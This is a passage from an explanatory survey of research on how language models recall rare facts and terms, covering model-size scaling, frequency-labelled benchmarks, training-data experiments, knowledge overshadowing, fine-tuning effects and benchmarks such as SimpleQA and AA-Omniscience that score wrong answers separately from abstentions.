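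An S-shaped curve also makes straight-line forecasts unreliable. In tier 6, the 1.6-trillion-parameter open model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 16.5% without thinking, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%. At the unrounded slope for open models, 7.7 points per tenfold increase in parameters, GPT-5.5 would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to score that well, but Li estimates that it has about 4.7 trillion, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The earlier forecast of a quintillion parameters could be wrong for the same reason. However, Li didn't use the questions from either earlier paper, and the size estimate for GPT-5.5 is based on its score on this same test, so it isn't independent evidence of how large a model must be to reach that score.

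Leading models know much more than those of 2022. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% on the whole test, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5%. For about three years, Li and some colleagues also asked new models about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o knew that the contest existed but invented the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones from 2023, and by April 2026 several models could name challenges from more than one year. This is only one example of models starting to recall facts about a rare subject instead of inventing them, and people may have written more about the contest in the meantime. Rare facts are still hard for the best models, which score about 22% to 28% on tier 7, and Li attributes part of that to lucky or partly informed guesses.

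The test's design makes the pattern look tidier than it would on a random sample of rare facts. Li assigned questions to tiers by which reference models answered them, so tier 1 had to be easy for small models and tier 7 had to be hard for nearly all the models. Li also dropped the questions that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one got wrong, about 15% of the total. Some of those were probably ambiguous, but removing them also strengthens the link between size and accuracy. Tier 6 consists of questions that one leading closed model could answer, which gave other leading models with similar training text an advantage there.

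Larger models usually train on more text as well, so the 15.9 points are not purely an effect of size. Newer training methods seem to have added little by themselves. Li found that open models of equal size released between September 2023 and June 2026 improved by only 0.13 points a month. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.33, so a gain of about 4 points a year is possible.

### Newer tests that label questions by frequency

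Later studies repeated the basic finding with other questions and other definitions of rarity. *Head-to-Tail*, a benchmark by Sun and colleagues, divides its questions among very popular, moderately popular and obscure subjects, which it calls head, torso and tail. *TailNLG* (Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy on this benchmark fell consistently as subjects became less common. Draetta and colleagues studied models that turn database entries into sentences. On one family of measures, which compares the meaning of a sentence with that of a reference, the output tended to be worse for rare subjects, even though the prompt supplied all the facts.

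*LMEnt* (2025) combines the two original approaches by sorting PopQA questions by how many passages of training text mention both the subject and the answer. Its models are small, but they were all trained on the same Wikipedia text, so differences between them can't come from differences in data. The 600-million-parameter model scored higher than a one-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on a much broader mix of text. A small model's training text can evidently matter more than its size on questions drawn from Wikidata.

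*Beyond Math and Code* (2026) reports how much an extra round of training improved the PopQA results of six newer open models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. It does not repeat the original measurement. The average gain was 7.0 points on the least popular quarter of the questions and 12.3 points on the most popular quarter. Popular facts had also benefited most from greater model size in 2022.

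A subject's popularity also affects how low a model ranks the correct answer when it gets a question wrong. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined 500 questions that Mistral-7B, an open model, had answered wrongly while giving its answer a probability of at least 95%. The researchers ranked every token the model could have produced by probability and found the position of the correct answer's first token. Its median rank was 6 for TriviaQA questions, which are mostly about familiar subjects, and 42 for PopQA questions, many of which are about obscure ones. In about a third of the PopQA errors, it was not among the first 100.

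Most of these tests score one short answer per question, but a definition usually contains several claims. *Beyond Questions* (2026) comes closer to testing definitions by measuring both precision (the share of a model's statements that are correct) and recall (the share of known facts that the model produces). It covers 600 subjects in three popularity bands, based on the number of Wikidata statements about each subject.

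| Model | Precision, from least to most popular | Recall, from least to most popular |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69%, 64%, 62% | 34%, 34%, 47% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37%, 43%, 48% | 35%, 37%, 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 46%, 43%, 43% | 9%, 9%, 9% |

As expected, DeepSeek V3.2 made more errors about obscure subjects and produced fewer of the known facts about them. GPT-5.4 also produced fewer of the known facts about obscure subjects, but a slightly larger share of its output about them was correct. Llama 4 Scout produced so little about any subject that popularity made almost no difference. A model can therefore recall fewer facts about rare subjects without a larger share of its statements being false, at least if it makes fewer statements about those subjects.

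### Benchmarks that use "long-tail" in other senses

Some recent benchmarks describe their questions as long-tail but provide less information about frequency than that label suggests. *MINTQA* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2024) does measure a fact's popularity, by counting how often it occurs in Wikipedia. On the simplest of its 17,887 questions, which need only one fact, GPT-4o answered 78% correctly and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 answered 50%. The set includes both popular and unpopular facts by design, so neither figure measures accuracy on rare facts alone.

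MINTQA also tested whether models choose to look up facts that are too obscure to answer from memory. GPT-4o chose to answer directly 93% of the time, and its choice between the two was appropriate in only 37% of cases. Models generally chose better when the issue was whether a fact was new than whether it was popular. The researchers suggest that newness is the clearer signal.

*LPFQA* (2025) takes its 430 tasks from professional forums in seven fields and tests specialist terminology, among other things. ByteDance uses it to evaluate its models, according to the *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026). The tasks are closer than PopQA's questions to the vocabulary people might look up. But they count as long-tail because they come from professional forums, and many also require reasoning, so a wrong answer may have nothing to do with how often a term appears in training text.

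In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (August 2026), Pan, Lu and colleagues collected web pages that a common quality filter would remove from training text and looked for facts on which the pages disagreed. They turned 402 such disagreements into a benchmark of 1,094 questions and asked 32 models to give every version they knew. The best model, Kimi K3, gave both versions 52% of the time and just one 45% of the time. On 2% of the questions, it gave neither version or added a wrong answer.

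That 2% does not mean that models are reliable on rare facts, because in many cases the fact is well known and only the second version of it is rare. One question asks for Mother Teresa's date of birth, which different sources give as 26 or 27 August 1910, and others concern Frederick Douglass and Marilyn Monroe. The researchers also kept a question only if authoritative sources, such as Wikipedia, supported both answers. Model size still made a large difference, with failures in the Qwen3.5 family falling from 81% for the 2-billion-parameter model to 8.5% for the 397-billion-parameter one.

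Pan and colleagues counted how many documents in a public corpus supported each version, then used a regression to separate the effects of the two counts. When the more common version had more support (by one standard deviation, on a logarithmic scale), the failure rate was 10 points lower. When the less common version had more support, models gave both versions 15 points more often, but the failure rate hardly changed. A model may therefore omit a claim about a frequently mentioned subject if that claim is rare in the training text. Similarly, a model may give only the everyday sense of a word that also has a specialist sense. Pan and colleagues describe the regression results as associations because most of the models' actual training text is secret.

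### What the correlation leaves open

A model could score lower on rare facts than on common ones even if it had learned both equally well. For example, obscure people often share their names with other people. Li found that about 12% of the Wikidata questions in the three hardest tiers could refer to more than one person or thing, and had to add details such as a country or year. PopQA's templates include no such details, so a model could give the correct occupation of a different George Rankin and be marked wrong.

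Answer keys are also less reliable for obscure subjects. When Li checked a wider range of candidate questions from Wikidata against other web sources, between 33% and 46% of the most obscure ones failed the check. Some apparent errors on obscure subjects may therefore be correct answers that the key marks as wrong. However, ambiguity had little effect on Li's own results, as removing 89 questions flagged mainly for shared names changed the size estimates for leading models by less than 5%.

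Frequency also correlates with other properties of the text. A fact that appears in 10,000 documents probably appears in many different wordings and in better sources, and developers often repeat Wikipedia during training. A correlation can't show whether the model benefited from repetition, variety or quality. Kandpal and colleagues went beyond correlation by retraining a model without the relevant documents, which lowered its accuracy on the affected questions.

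None of these studies measures how accuracy on definitions varies with frequency. The document-counting method needs an answer that is a named thing, like Florence, and the meaning of a legal doctrine has no database entry to search for. *When Not to Trust Language Models* leaves open whether its findings apply to knowledge other than facts about named entities. They probably do, since a model learns definitions from the same text in the same way, but the size of the effect could be quite different when the model can guess part of a term's meaning.

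A model can also have low accuracy without hallucinating often, because Li's scoring gives no credit for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Claude Opus fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 61.9% in version 4.8, and Li thinks this is mainly because the newer model declines to answer more often, not because it knows less.

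## Experiments that change what a model is trained on

Researchers change only the training text to test whether extra mentions of a term make a model more accurate. If accuracy then changes, the change in the text is probably the cause.

### Deleting documents

Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web text. They then chose 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency band (1 to 10 relevant documents, 10 to 100, and so on) and deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of the collection. A second model, trained from scratch on the remaining text, was much less accurate than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents.

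The second model had less text to train on, so it trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. The shorter training could also have lowered accuracy on the affected questions, the only ones Kandpal and colleagues looked at. But a slight overall decline is unlikely to explain a large drop on the questions that the original training text had covered best.

The experiment reveals little about the rarest facts because both models did poorly on them. If the first model answered 5 of 100 such questions correctly, deleting the documents could eliminate at most 5 correct answers, and two training runs might differ by that much by chance. Deletion also reduces the number of documents about each fact to zero. The experiment therefore shows that a model needs some documents about a well-covered fact to answer questions about it, but not how much accuracy would improve if a term's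 mentions rose from five to fifty.

### Inserting invented facts

Researchers can also add invented facts, which cannot have been in a model's earlier training data. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, wrote 120 passages about fictional subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and inserted the passages into the ordinary text. Each passage appeared once in one version of the experiment, ten times in identical wording in another, and ten times in different wordings in a third. They then tracked the probability that the model assigned to the correct words in test sentences.

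Each encounter raised that probability almost immediately, and further training on other text lowered it again, quickly at first and then more slowly. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each encounter than the smaller one. A model that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per encounter than one that had trained on 170 billion.

Chang and colleagues suggest that a model learns a fact only if the fact recurs before the model has lost the gain from the previous encounter. They use "learnability threshold" to mean the longest interval between encounters that still allows learning. If the threshold were 100 billion tokens, a fact would need about 20 evenly spaced mentions in a collection of 2 trillion tokens. Doubling the collection would not help if the fact were still mentioned only once every 200 billion tokens.

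This would explain why some rare facts never become reliable however long training lasts, but it is a hypothesis. The researchers estimated the threshold by extrapolating from their forgetting curves, and they measured probabilities instead of asking the models questions. The threshold also depends on how developers train the model. When the model processed 128 text sequences in each step instead of 2,048, the estimated threshold was dozens of times shorter, so no fixed number of mentions separates the facts a model can learn from those it can't.

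Training on identical copies produced larger immediate gains than training on varied wording, but the model forgot that material slightly faster, and the two methods had similar results by the end of the experiment. For reworded test sentences, the difference in forgetting disappeared in the model that had trained longest.

### Small artificial worlds

Researchers have more control when they write all the training text themselves. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 44 million parameters on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and location. They tested the model on wordings it had not seen used for that person, so it could not pass by repeating a memorized sentence.

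The model learned in three stages. It first learned which answers were common overall, such as which cities were often birthplaces. Its performance then stayed flat for a long period, during which it knew almost nothing about individuals. Finally, it began to connect each name with the right details. The flat period was longer when the training data covered more people, and therefore had fewer biographies of each. During that period, the model was developing the internal connections that carry information from a name to where the answer is needed. The flat period disappeared when the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had finished this stage.

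A model in the first stage would define a rare term as the right general type of thing but get the details wrong. However, Zucchet and colleagues found that confident errors about people absent from the training text began only in the third stage, when the model also began to acquire knowledge about the people in that text. The model was still less confident about the absent people than about the others.

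Making some people appear much more often than others in the training data shortened the flat period, because the model could develop the necessary connections from the common people. It then learned about the rare people more slowly. Training on a small group first and on everyone afterward worked better than using either an equal or an unequal mix throughout.

#### Storage capacity and exposures

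Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used similar biographies to measure how many bits of knowledge a model can store. Their models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A birthplace chosen from 200 cities takes about 7.6 bits, and a full set of details about one person, not counting the name, takes about 47.6.

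The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, in varied wordings, and about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times. Allen-Zhu and Li then filled seven-eighths of the training text with other biographies, to imitate web text that contains little worth learning.

| Other text in the training data | Appearances of each useful fact | Useful bits stored per parameter, approximately |
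|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 2 |
| None | 100 | 1 |
| Biographies of 100 million other people | 100 | 0.05 |
| Biographies of 100 million other people | 300 | 0.3 |
| Biographies of 100 million other people | 1,000 | 0.8 |
| Biographies of 1,000 other people, repeated very often | 100 | 1 |
| Biographies of 100 million other people, with a marker before each useful text | 100 | 0.5 |

A fact's chance of being stored depends on the surrounding text as well as on how often the fact appears. Other rare facts interfered with storage far more than repetitive text did. The marker was a special token. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that putting a website's name before each document could have the same effect, since a model can learn which sites are worth remembering.

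Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that, at 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. If so, today's much larger models would have plenty of room for rare terms, and the main obstacle would be too few exposures. But estimates of capacity vary. Li cites a later figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter, and an estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

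#### Varying the share of facts seen once

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship that the singleton theorem predicts. They began with bigram models, which choose each word based on the previous one, and trained each model on 10,000 film records. Each record listed two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also increased, which is why the share of false records could stay below the singleton rate.

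Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small language models; that is, they continued the models' training on 10,000 invented biographies. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and the models again produced fewer false statements when it was lower. This fits the direction of the theorem's prediction, but the exact relationship varied considerably between models and datasets.

Miao and Kearns also found that repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training reduced T5-Small's false statements by about 40%. The model became overconfident about the repeated facts and generated them more often, leaving less probability for false ones. Repetition did not improve the model's answers to direct questions, which continued to improve slowly without it. It would therefore do little for someone asking for the definition of a rare term, unless the developers had happened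 to repeat that term. Miao and Kearns suggest repeating the facts seen only once instead of a random selection, but did not test this.

#### Limits of artificial data

Late repetition reduced false statements in the two T5 models but increased them in two GPT-2 models, where early repetition reduced them by 8% to 10%. Because the effect of timing differed between these two kinds of small network, it is risky to assume that either result holds for a model a thousand times larger.

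Artificial facts are also simpler than definitions, since a large model may already have learned about the parts of a rare term, its field and several related terms. This could let the model learn the definition from a single mention, or lead it to confuse the term with a related one. Experiments on a small model trained only on biographies can't show which is more likely.

The facts treated as rare in these experiments are often fairly common. A fact with 100 exposures would not count as rare for Jung and Gonen, whose cut-off is 15 phrase matches. Allen-Zhu and Li's closest example of truly rare facts is the text about 100 million other people, each of whom appeared less than once on average. The models learned almost nothing about these people.

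### Knowledge overshadowing

A model can also get a fact wrong because a similar fact is much more common. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) call this knowledge overshadowing. It depends on relative frequency, so it can affect facts that are not especially rare.

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, by many of the same researchers, gives the example of asking DeepSeek-V3 who wrote "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures: How does Inductive Bias Influence Scaling". The correct answer is Yi Tay, but the model named an author of a different, better-known paper about scaling laws. The phrase "scaling laws" appears in many texts and is strongly associated with the better-known paper, while the rest of the title appears in far fewer texts and is associated with Tay. If the rest of the title has too little effect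 on the model's probabilities, the model answers as though the question were about scaling laws in general.

The same mechanism could explain why a model sometimes gives a rare term the meaning of a common one. A statute of limitations usually sets a deadline that runs from when a legal claim arises, while a statute of repose sets one that runs from an earlier event, such as the completion of a building. Both phrases contain "statute of" and appear in similar sentences. If "repose" has too little effect on the model's output, the model will define a statute of limitations instead. Neither paper tests definitions, so this is only a possible explanation.

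To test whether imbalanced training data causes such errors, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned five models on invented facts in which one kind of statement outnumbered a similar kind by between 10 to 1 and 100 to 1. They calculated a hallucination rate by dividing the share of questions about the rarer kind that received the common kind's answer by the share of questions about the common kind that the model answered correctly. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the rate on questions about an event's location was 51% at a ratio of 10 to 1 and 74% at 100 to 1.

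*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* reports that the hallucination rate rises by about the same amount each time the imbalance is multiplied by a given factor. The rate also rises when the two statements share more words and differ in fewer. Models should therefore be especially likely to confuse long technical phrases that differ by one word. A curve fitted to models trained on random sequences of tokens predicted the rates for fine-tuned models with an average relative error of 8%.

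Both papers also conclude that larger models overshadow more, which would limit the benefit of size for rare terms. The 2024 paper's evidence for this is weak. Its comparison on random sequences includes five sizes of one model family, Pythia. At an imbalance of 100 to 1, the rate was 96% for the smallest model (160 million parameters) and 93% for the largest (2.8 billion). Averaged over all four imbalances, the rates were 77% and 82%. Bigger differences appear only between families, which differ in more than size.

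A model that fails to give a rarer fact may still have stored it. The 2025 paper describes a method that removes words from the prompt to find those with too little influence, then adjusts the output probabilities to increase their influence. This raised Llama 2's accuracy on questions about when events happened from 41% to 65% without further training.

### Fine-tuning on new facts

A developer who wants a model to define certain rare terms correctly could fine-tune it on their definitions. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that training on new facts can make a model get other facts wrong that it previously got right. They tested PaLM 2-S, a Google model, with questions based on Wikidata. Before fine-tuning, they generated 170 answers to each question using varied prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if every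 answer was wrong. They divided the known facts into three groups by how consistently the model got them right.

They then fine-tuned separate copies of the model, each on facts from one group. The table gives the share of test questions that each copy answered correctly, either when the researchers stopped training at its best point or after 50 passes through the examples. The last column covers only the facts that the original model knew most reliably.

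| Facts used for fine-tuning | All questions, best stopping point | All questions, 50 passes | Best-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known very reliably | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Known fairly reliably | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Barely known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

After 50 passes through the unknown facts, the model got almost half of its best-known facts wrong. When the researchers trained other copies of the model on a mix of known and unknown facts, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts the model had learned. Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, mainly because the model learns unknown facts slowly and had not yet learned most of them. Early stopping is therefore of little use to a developer who wants to teach a model new terms.

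Zucchet and colleagues saw the same problem in a model trained on artificial biographies. When they fine-tuned it on new people, its recall of facts about the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing the original biographies into the fine-tuning data helped only partly.

Training on unknown facts may cause errors by teaching a model to answer whether or not it knows, or by disturbing stored facts that resemble the new ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, compared these explanations by changing only the names in the new facts. After learning that an invented city called "Bergadena" is in Greece, a model made errors about real cities such as Milan. When the researchers replaced the invented names with random codes, the model forgot almost nothing, even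 after a million new facts. A habit of answering regardless of knowledge should have caused similar damage in both cases, so the results favor the explanation that new facts disturb similar stored ones. New technical terms usually look like existing words, which may make them harder to add without causing such errors.

Kaplan and colleagues also repeated Gekhman's experiment with newer models of 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning again reduced accuracy on facts that the models had known, by about 15 percentage points from its peak. When they added a penalty for moving too far from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of the same model, a method called self-distillation, the drop shrank to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. This suggests that Gekhman's result reflects a problem with the usual training method more than an unavoidable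 effect of teaching new facts.

### Rewriting rare documents

Developers can also give a model more exposure to a rare document by training it on many rewrites of that document. Varying the wording matters as well as repeating the content. Allen-Zhu and Li cite earlier work in which models trained on a single fixed biography of each person could reproduce the text but answered almost no questions about it.

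*Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) introduced EntiGraph, a method that uses a language model to write the new versions. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes how EntiGraph first lists the important people, things and ideas in a document, then writes new texts about how they are related. A document with 30 such items has 435 possible pairs, so even a short source can yield many different texts.

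In the main experiment, GPT-4 expanded a collection of 1.3 million tokens about 350-fold, to 455 million. The researchers then continued the pretraining of Llama 3 8B on this text. The model's accuracy on questions about the original documents rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of new text, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points but required adding twice as much text as the previous one.

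In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) let the model choose how to study each document and generate its own training text. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way on the relevant Wikipedia documents scored 66% on a subset of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The reported improvement implies that ordinary fine-tuning scored about 16%. On FinanceBench, which asks about companies' financial filings, the model scored 26% after studying the source documents, up from about 10%.

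Lin and colleagues also applied the method to all of Wikipedia. Their 8-billion-parameter model, WikiExpert, outperformed models with hundreds of billions of parameters on factual questions. Training it took a trillion generated tokens, well over 100 times the length of English Wikipedia. Most developers could not afford to do this for the whole web, but a company could do it for a few thousand pages about its own products.

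Rewriting can also introduce errors. When Allen-Zhu and Li had Llama 2 write 40 versions of each biography, some versions contained invented details. These inventions barely reduced how much correct knowledge the trained models could store, probably because they usually differed from one version to the next. But if a rewriting model consistently misreads a rare term, every version will repeat the mistake. Rewriting also cannot correct an error in the original page.

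## Question answering tests that separate wrong answers from abstentions

A model will lack some facts no matter how much text it trains on, and the harm depends on whether it guesses or declines to answer. Most tests give a wrong answer and an abstention the same score, but a few newer ones count them separately.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Under right-or-wrong scoring, even an unlikely guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues state this formally as Observation 1, which holds whatever probabilities the test-taker assigns to the possible answers. The result also applies to models that can search for documents, since a search may not find the answer.

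Kalai and colleagues then looked at how ten widely used benchmarks score "I don't know" and found that nine give it no credit. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate responses from 1 to 10, and under its instructions, an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Language models also grade answers on three of the other nine benchmarks, and they may sometimes give credit for a convincing wrong answer.

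A developer who cared only about these scores would build a model that always answers. But models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer, so developers evidently have some choice about this.

### Confidence thresholds

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

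p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 0.9 means a penalty of 9. At 0.75 the penalty is 3, although the first version of the paper prints 2, which would make guessing worthwhile at any confidence above two-thirds. A threshold of zero gives ordinary right-or-wrong scoring.

Several Indian entrance exams penalize wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Researchers had also used such penalties in hallucination tests, mostly without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues argue that the confidence threshold for answering should be explicit, because one model can then be the best at every threshold by answering only when its confidence is high enough. If the penalty is unstated, the scoring rule may determine whether a cautious model or one that guesses more often scores best. They also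 want the thresholds added to the main benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if most other tests still reward guessing.

They did not measure whether existing models would follow such instructions. One could test this by asking the same questions at several thresholds and seeing whether the share of wrong answers falls as the threshold rises.

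### SimpleQA and its successor

Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI introduced SimpleQA, an early and influential test of this kind, in the 2024 paper *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. It has 4,326 short questions, each with one correct answer, and a grading model sorts responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted. GPT-4o got 38% right and 61% wrong, and declined 1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 29% right and 36% wrong, and declined 35%. GPT-4o was clearly better by accuracy alone, but it also gave many more wrong answers.

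OpenAI's post about the paper by Kalai and colleagues gives a starker example from the same test. Two small OpenAI thinking models had nearly equal accuracy, 24% for o4-mini and 22% for GPT-5-thinking-mini, but o4-mini answered 75% of the questions wrongly, compared with 26% for the newer model.

SimpleQA's summary score still encourages guessing. It is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. This simplifies to twice the share of all questions answered correctly, divided by one plus the share attempted. One more guess therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. For example, a model scoring 0.4 would gain on average from giving an answer that was 21% likely to be right.

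In 2025, Lukas Haas and colleagues at Google released SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions with duplicates removed and faulty answers corrected. When the test was released, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best summary score, 55.6 out of 100. In November 2025, Google reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Readers can't tell from that figure alone how many of the remaining questions the model answered wrongly and how many it declined.

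### AA-Omniscience

The SimpleQA paper also suggested subtracting points for wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built *AA-Omniscience* around that idea for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or dropped those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models.

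One question is about the heating value of coal coke, which must be given to one decimal place. Another resembles a definition in reverse, with a description of a tool for studying "ensembles of linked action situations" as the question and the tool's acronym, NAS (Network of Action Situations), as the answer.

The models get no documents or tools. The prompt tells them to be clear when they don't know, because that is better than a wrong answer, but it doesn't mention a penalty or a threshold. A grading model then classifies each response as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or an abstention (a). For coal coke, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect. The three main measures are:

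- Accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

The denominator of the hallucination rate is the number of questions that the model didn't answer correctly. *PhantomBench* divides by all questions, so readers can't compare the two rates.

At launch, GPT-5 at its high setting failed to answer 61% of the questions correctly and gave a wrong answer to 81% of those, which is 49% of all questions. Its index was therefore about 39 − 49, or −10. The same arithmetic gives the other wrong-answer shares:

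| Model, November 2025 | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | about −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | about −6 |

Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives Haiku's hallucination rate as both 26% and 28%. The higher rate would lower Haiku's index score to about −8, which is still above GPT-5's.

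Haiku beat GPT-5 on the index despite answering fewer than half as many questions correctly, but that ranking depends on the penalty for wrong answers. The index subtracts one point for each, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5. Jackson and colleagues suggest a later version could subtract half a point instead. GPT-5 would then score about 14 and Haiku about 5. The two models would tie at a penalty of roughly 0.83 points. A user might reasonably prefer GPT-5 if they can easily check its answers, and Haiku otherwise.

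Only three of the 36 models tested at launch scored above zero, the score a program would get by declining every question. Among models with downloadable weights, the larger ones were generally more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Extra size seems to have helped them store facts more than it helped them decline questions they couldn't answer.

### Knowing more and declining more

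A model's hallucination rate can fall because it knows more or because it declines more often. It can also rise when the model improves. Take the earlier example of a model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 30 wrongly and declines 10, and suppose that its responses to ten questions change:

| Change | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
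| None | 60 | 30 | 10 | 75% | 30 |
| It declines 10 questions that it used to get wrong | 60 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 40 |
| It learns the answers to 10 questions that it used to get wrong | 70 | 20 | 10 | 67% | 50 |
| It learns the answers to 10 questions that it used to decline | 70 | 30 | 0 | 100% | 40 |
| It declines 10 questions that it used to get right | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% | 20 |

In the fourth row, the model gives more correct answers and no more wrong ones, yet its hallucination rate rises to 100%. In the last row, the model becomes less useful, but its hallucination rate falls. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without the model's accuracy.

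In a later table for the original question set, Artificial Analysis lists a small model, MiniCPM5-1B, with the lowest rate, 1%. The model almost never gave a wrong answer when it lacked the right one, but the rate doesn't measure how much it knew. A user looking up rare terms would probably get very few definitions from it.

OpenAI's models improved mainly by declining to answer more often. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at their maximum setting, while accuracy rose by 4 points. If accuracy went from 58% to 62%, for example, wrong answers fell from about 39% of all questions to about 19%. New knowledge could account for at most 4 of those 20 points. The rest must come from questions that the older model guessed wrongly and the newer one declined or answered partially.

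### Scores in autumn 2026

The best accuracy on the original questions also rose, from 39% at launch in November 2025 to 67% by autumn 2026, for Claude Fable 5.1. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had made public, and added new ones. Most models therefore score lower on the new set, and scores on the two versions aren't comparable.

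| Model (setting), version 1.1 | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | about 69% | about 22% | 46 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | probably 66% or more | 59% | probably 20% or less | probably 46 or more |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | about 59% | 11% | about 5% | 54 |
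| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | below 50% | 4% | 2% to 4% | 46 or less |

The index is now called the net score. Most of the figures come from the public results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and those marked "about" follow from the formulas. For example, Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply an accuracy of about 59%. Argon's net score was not among the top three, so it was at most 46, which means its accuracy was below 50%.

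Artificial Analysis published the 50% figure for Opus 5.5 in October, and it is consistent with the model's net score. The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which also ranks the model second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy should therefore be at least the 66% that Opus 5.5 reached at its best setting.

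Both Gemini models have low hallucination rates, but Carbon also has much more knowledge. Its share of correct answers was about 9 percentage points lower than Fable 5.1's, and its share of wrong answers was about 17 points lower. Excluding partially correct responses, about 93% of Carbon's answers were right, compared with about 76% of Fable's. Fable is still better for someone who wants the most correct answers and can check them.

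Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its overall ranking of models, where accuracy counts for 10% and the hallucination rate for 5%. This partly meets Kalai and colleagues' request for a penalty for guessing in a prominent ranking. But Artificial Analysis doesn't state how confident a model should be before answering, and this threshold differs between models because the hallucination rate is a ratio. With the scores in the table, Carbon would gain from answering one more question if its answer were more than about 58% likely to be right, while Opus 5.5 would need about 84%.

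### Questions with no answer

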